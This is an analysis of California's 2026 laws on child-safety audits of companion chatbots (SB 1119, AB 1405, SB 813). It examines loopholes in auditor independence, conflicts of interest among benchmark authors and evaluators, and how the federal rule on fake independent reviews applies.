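SB 1119 applies to operators, companies that make companion chatbots available to users in California. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), covers four kinds of harm to people under 18. One is "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". This leaves out mild harm, and an operator could argue that it also leaves out harm that only an unusually vulnerable child would suffer. However, operators must also take reasonable measures against specific behaviours, such as excessive flattery or encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, whether or not severe harm follows.

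| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | AB 1405 takes effect |
| 1 July 2027 | Operators must start assessing risks to children and applying the law's protections |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the state's criteria for designating evaluators under SB 813 |
| 1 January 2029 | First audits are due, and auditors must register with the state |
| 1 January 2032 | Smaller operators lose their exemption from audits |

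A chatbot that launches after the 2029 deadline needs an audit before it opens to the public and another every two years. It needs one sooner if the operator plans a major change that the operator's risk assessment links to a greater risk for children. Because the operator writes that assessment, it largely decides whether a new version needs an early audit. Developers often release several versions in two years, so a parent may be relying on an audit of a chatbot that has since changed a lot.

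Until 2032, operators whose gross revenue was below $500 million in the previous calendar year do not need an audit. They still have to assess risks and protect children, but no outsider has to check that they do. The exemption spares start-ups an expense they might struggle to afford. It probably also covers many companies that sell only companion chatbots, whose users may be more attached to the product than people who use a general-purpose chatbot for homework. An operator of any size can avoid the audit by keeping children off its chatbot. The audits do not cover harm to adults.

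### What the auditor checks and who sees the report

The auditor examines the operator's internal controls and judges whether the operator has done what the law requires. The report must describe the operator's policies, the measures it took against risks to children, how it tested those measures, and any material violation of the law. The auditor does not have to simulate conversations with the chatbot, so evidence about emotional harm will come mainly from the operator's own tests.

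Auditors are entitled to all the documents they reasonably need. To protect trade secrets, privacy or security, the operator can make them read the documents on its premises and restrict their notes.

The full report goes to the operator, which must keep it for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards. Within 30 business days, the operator sends California's attorney general a summary. A company officer attests that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days, the operator posts a "high-level summary" on its website.

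The attorney general can request the full report only "for cause", which the law does not define. The operator may redact trade secrets and private information but has to explain what it withheld. The report then stays confidential, though the attorney general can use it to enforce the law.

In most cases, the regulator will see only the company's summary of the audit. If the summary omits a serious problem, the attorney general has less reason to ask for the full report. Other sources could still provide cause to request it, such as the public complaints system that the attorney general must set up by 2028. A misleading summary might also break the law, which carries penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. But SB 1119 gives auditors no express right to correct a summary that misrepresents their findings.

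An earlier draft of the bill would have given the regulator much more information. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the late-June version, which would have required annual audits and sent every report to the attorney general. That version would also have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data. If the data had identified the auditors, researchers could perhaps have checked whether some were consistently lenient, much as Baghai and Becker did with Indian credit ratings. Lawmakers removed all of these provisions before the bill passed.

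### Two versions of the audit section

SB 1119 leaves the rules for auditors to AB 1405. Lawmakers did not know whether AB 1405 would also pass, so they wrote two versions of SB 1119's audit section. The version that relies on AB 1405 applies if that bill becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and it has no later starting date of its own, so it meets both conditions. The other version, which has its own rules for auditors, would have applied only if AB 1405 had failed.

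The difference matters because the two sets of rules are not equally strict on every point.

| | Unused version of SB 1119 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Neither the auditor nor the operator may have a financial interest in the other | The auditor may have no interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity |
| Pay that depends on the result | Banned | Not mentioned |
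| Auditing one's own work | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Staff moves | Not mentioned | No job talks with the operator during the audit, and a 12-month wait for some of its former employees |
| Conflicts of interest listed in the report | Required | Not required |
| Auditor's signature | Under penalty of perjury | On a statement that the audit followed the law |

AB 1405 is stronger on self-review and staff moves, but its passage also removed the duty to list the audit team's conflicts of interest in the report. Its general ban on impaired objectivity should still rule out pay that depends on the audit's result, since few interests more obviously distort an auditor's judgment. The lost disclosure is harder to replace, because an auditor that considers a conflict harmless does not have to report it to anyone, including the attorney general.

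The official digest at the top of SB 1119 could mislead readers because it still describes an auditor's signature under penalty of perjury, a requirement that appears only in the law's unused version.

### How AB 1405 defines independence

AB 1405 covers any audit of the internal controls that an AI company needs in order to comply with California law. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. To register, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors supply their contact details, any certifications, the standards they follow and a description of their services in up to 500 words. They do not have to pass an examination or list their clients. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

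The main independence clause forbids an audit if the auditor has any financial, business, employment or other tie that could reasonably be expected to compromise its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie. Like the National Academies committee's definition of a conflict of interest, the test does not require anyone to show that the auditor was biased.

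A second clause bans auditors from evaluating their own work, including any system, control or assessment that they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee" (the company under audit). The law also requires the audit team to have the specialised expertise needed for the subject. For emotional harm, that should mean including someone who understands child psychology.

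The final law restricts auditors' job moves less than earlier drafts did. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, committee amendments in 2025 tightened limits on the "revolving door" between auditors and the companies they audit. Drafts from that period barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore begin job talks as soon as their part in the audit ends, and the hope of a job might soften the findings.

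AB 1405's independence clauses may also not cover the first audits, because they apply to "registered" auditors. Operators that already offer a chatbot to children must have their first audit by 1 January 2029, the day registration becomes compulsory, so most of the work will take place in 2028. Unless the agency opens its registry early, operators could use unregistered firms for these audits. SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but the version that applies does not define independence.

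Another clause in AB 1405 exempts audits under other laws that become operative before AB 1405's own "effective dates". An operator might argue in court that SB 1119's audit section becomes operative before the 2029 registration date, so its audits are exempt. The court would probably reject this reading because it would defeat the purpose of having SB 1119 rely on AB 1405, but the agency could prevent the dispute by clarifying the dates.

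### The exemption for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms automatically satisfy AB 1405's independence standards if they follow their own profession's rules during the audit. These rules include California's accountancy law and the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which has requirements on independence and competence. The exemption makes some sense because accountants have had detailed independence rules for decades, and a second set might add cost without much benefit.

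However, the exemption also covers any further standards that the agency adopts. If the agency later barred auditors that sell a competing chatbot, an accounting firm with a stake in such a product could reply that it has to meet only the accounting profession's rules. Those rules might lead to the same result, but the agency would not control them or the firm's discipline. Other auditors that break the law risk removal from the registry, but if the agency finds that an accounting firm has broken it, the agency must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

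The large accounting firms also sell consulting services, mainly to companies they do not audit. AB 1405 does not stop them from auditing one chatbot operator while advising its competitors.

### Three invented vendors

Suppose an operator with $2 billion in annual revenue needs an audit in 2029 and is considering three vendors, none of which is an accounting firm. One sells a rival chatbot, another sold safety-training data to the operator, and the third wrote the benchmark that the operator cites in its risk assessment.

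| Vendor | What the text settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a rival chatbot | It cannot be the auditor if its interests would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity | Whether being a competitor is enough |
| Sold the operator safety training data | It cannot audit work it did for the operator | Whether a standard dataset counts, and how long an old sale matters |
| Wrote the benchmark the operator cites | No independence rule applies unless it is also the auditor | Whether a public benchmark counts as the auditor's own work for the operator |

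The rival should probably not be allowed to do the audit. It gains customers if the operator looks unsafe, and a reasonable person would expect that financial interest to affect its objectivity. The rival could answer that the clause begins by requiring independence "from the auditee", and that a competitor with no shares, contracts or staff in common with the operator meets that requirement.

The bill's history favours the stricter reading. An earlier draft banned only a financial interest "in the auditee", and the final version dropped those words and added a reference to objectivity. But the final text does not mention competitors, whereas the EU's AI Act does in its rules for the bodies that check high-risk systems. A regulation or a court would therefore have to settle the point.

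An operator is unlikely to hire its rival as an auditor. The rival is much more likely to publish a low rating of the operator's chatbot, which AB 1405 does not restrict because a public ranking is not an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The rival could score every competing chatbot without registering or disclosing that it sells one itself.

Whether the data supplier can audit the operator depends on what it sold. If its clinicians wrote thousands of example replies to distressed teenagers specifically for this operator, those replies are part of how the operator reduces risk. The audit has to examine the operator's safety measures and how it tested them, so the supplier would be judging its own work, which AB 1405 bans. The ban has no time limit, so it would still apply in 2029 to a supplier that did the work in 2026 if the operator still relied on that work.

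If the supplier sold the same dataset to 20 companies, it could argue that it did not develop the data "for the auditee". The general clause on business relationships might still exclude the supplier, especially if it hoped to sell the operator an updated version. The 12-month rule would not apply, because it covers individuals the operator employed, not outside contractors.

AB 1405 does less to restrict sales after the audit. Auditors must, where appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably fix each fault they find. The law does not expressly stop them from selling those measures to the operator the following week, whereas the EU's rules for large online platforms ban related sales for a year after an audit. The auditor could not later audit its own fix, but if an audit earns $200,000 and the fix earns $2 million, it has good reason to find faults it can repair and give up the next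 audit.

### Who wrote the benchmark

SB 1119 gives benchmark authors an official role but imposes no rules on them. An operator's risk assessment must cite the publicly available benchmarks and research it consulted when developing its evaluations, and describe any child safety organisation, expert or researcher it consulted about new methods. The operator does not have to report what any of these people or groups sell, who funds them or whether it is their customer.

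None of the three laws requires the author of a benchmark to be independent. AB 1405 covers registered auditors, and writing a benchmark is not auditing. SB 813 requires evaluators who seek designation to list the benchmarks they propose to use, but not to say who wrote them. A therapy company could therefore write a benchmark that favours its own chatbot without coming under an independence rule, even if operators cite the benchmark in documents that the law requires.

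The law limits how much an operator can rely on someone else's test. An operator that uses only public benchmarks must justify not carrying out other evaluations, and one that did carry out others must describe them. This should discourage operators from running only one convenient benchmark. But operators only have to publish a general child safety policy, not the risk assessment, so the outsiders best placed to spot a biased or unsuitable test will often not know that an operator used it.

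A benchmark that an operator cites may also be unsuitable for children. VERA-MH, for instance, simulates only adults. An operator could reasonably cite it as a source of ideas for its own test, but not rely on its scores as evidence about 14-year-olds. The auditor would have to notice which of these the operator had done.

The benchmark's author might also want to be the auditor. It would then have to judge a risk assessment that relied partly on its own test, and finding the assessment inadequate might mean admitting that the test was inadequate too. AB 1405 forbids audits that require auditors to evaluate their own work, and its examples of such work include an "assessment". But those examples concern work done for the company under audit, and a public benchmark is made for anyone to use. It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers public benchmarks, which could matter a great deal because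 the same few people write most of the tests in this field.

The Government Operations Agency could resolve much of this by adopting further professional standards for auditors, which AB 1405 allows but does not require. The standards could classify competitors as conflicted, ban later sales for a fixed period, and make auditors report who wrote each benchmark that an operator relied on. The June draft of SB 1119 would have required the attorney general to write audit rules by 2028. More legislation may follow. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

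### State-designated evaluators

SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for evaluators with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 2028, the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating them as "independent verification organizations". No AI company has to hire one, and an auditor does not need the designation to do a child safety audit under SB 1119.

The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations accept payment from the company they assess "at reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the result. This bans the crudest way to buy a good rating, but the ordinary issuer-pays conflict remains.

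The agency must consider whether applicants for designation manage their conflicts of interest and are free from the assessed company's control. Each year, designated organisations must also report any changes in their funding or governance that affect their independence. These provisions could cover a vendor that sells a rival chatbot, but they do not mention competitors. The agency must also convene working groups on the criteria and include engineers from competing AI companies in them. These engineers know the technology well, but their employers may later hire the organisations that meet the criteria.

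The dispute over SB 813 began with an earlier, much more ambitious version from 2025, which would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers. A company whose AI system held a certificate would have had a defence against most lawsuits over injury or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called Fathom, the outside group that sponsored and promoted the bill, "an entity with hopes of becoming" one of these certifiers. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify.

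The committee's analysis warned that certifiers would have an inherent conflict of interest, because they could compete for clients by lowering their standards. It also noted that certifiers would audit their own independence from the AI industry. In one example, a companion chatbot running on certified AI encourages suicide, and the victim's family cannot sue the company. Several advocacy groups added that perhaps no organisation except the sponsor could meet the bill's requirements.

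Fathom had a conflict of interest by the standard definition, since it was promoting a law that could create a market for its own services. That does not show that it wrote the bill to enrich itself, because an organisation that believed in independent certification might both campaign for it and want to provide it. Lawmakers also knew that Fathom hoped to do this work when they considered the bill, whereas most readers of a safety rating know less about its publisher.

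The conflict became less serious as the bill changed. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) still listed Fathom as the sponsor in July 2026, but the final law gives certified products no immunity. A court may treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The law does not prevent Fathom from applying for a designation, but a designation is therefore worth much less to an evaluator and its clients than it would have been in 2025.

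The software industry objected that the state might designate unqualified evaluators. The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter to the bill's author, complained of "few objective minimum qualifications". Applicants would not need minimum experience, a record of similar work, recognised accreditation or independent proof that their methods worked. The Alliance argued that state designation would still make an evaluator look credible to customers and courts.

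The Alliance's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products these evaluators might assess, and the accounting firm EY, which could compete with the evaluators. In its letter, the Alliance favours risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves. Despite these interests, the letter describes the law accurately. SB 813 lists factors for the agency to consider but lets it set the minimum qualifications, so the designation could be demanding or nearly meaningless.

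International accreditation, the alternative the Alliance prefers, might even lead to stricter independence rules. For example, the inspection standard ISO/IEC 17020 excludes organisations from its Type A category if they make products that compete with those they inspect. California law has no such express exclusion.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 provides a standard for judging emotional harm. The July version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, but an amendment in late August removed the commission. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Such standards are mostly unavailable for judging how months of conversation affect a child, so two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

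### The federal rule on reviews that pose as independent

California's audit laws do not cover public ratings, but a federal rule on product reviews may cover some of them. The rule, published in Federal Register (2024), took effect that October. It forbids a business from falsely presenting a website or organisation it controls as providing independent reviews of a category of products that includes its own. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule, and courts can fine companies that knowingly break it. The maximum fine was $53,088 per violation as of December 2025, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025).

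The warning letter gives the example of companies that sold trampolines while running websites with supposedly independent trampoline ratings and certifications. The FTC brought that case under older law, but the new rule would now cover it. The rule isn't limited to particular products, so it would very probably apply to a company that sold a therapy chatbot, set up a "Chatbot Safety Institute", ranked its own product first and called the ranking independent. The FTC's staff say the rule also covers a company that invents a seal of approval and awards it to its own products.

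According to the staff's guidance, if a seller's ranking site expressly claims to be independent, a notice revealing who owns the site cannot correct the false claim. If the site only implies independence, the notice may be enough, depending on the overall impression. The guidance does not bind the courts.

The law is less clear for a company that keeps its evaluators separate from the rest of its business. The staff said a business may have an affiliated institute test its products if it does not misrepresent the reviews as independent, but they did not explain how separate the institute would have to be. They were more definite that a media company may publish independent critics' reviews of its own studio's films. A therapy company that hired outside clinicians to score its chatbot might make a similar argument, though the clinicians would be less independent if they had to use the company's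 scoring guide.

The rule would not cover many conflicts of interest in AI ratings. mpathic rates models from developers that may be its clients, but it did not rate a product of its own, so the rule does not seem to apply. Nor does it seem to apply to a benchmark author who publishes a test but no ratings. A nonprofit evaluator that sells nothing would fall outside the rule's definition of a business. The FTC could still act under its general powers if one of these organisations deceived consumers in some other way.

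Spring Health rates its own AI alongside general-purpose chatbots, which is the situation the rule addresses. But it publishes VERA-MH under its own name, and the rule prohibits a false claim of independence, not the conflict of interest itself. A company that openly presents its ratings as its own can score its rivals without breaking this rule, even if its choice of test cases favours its product.
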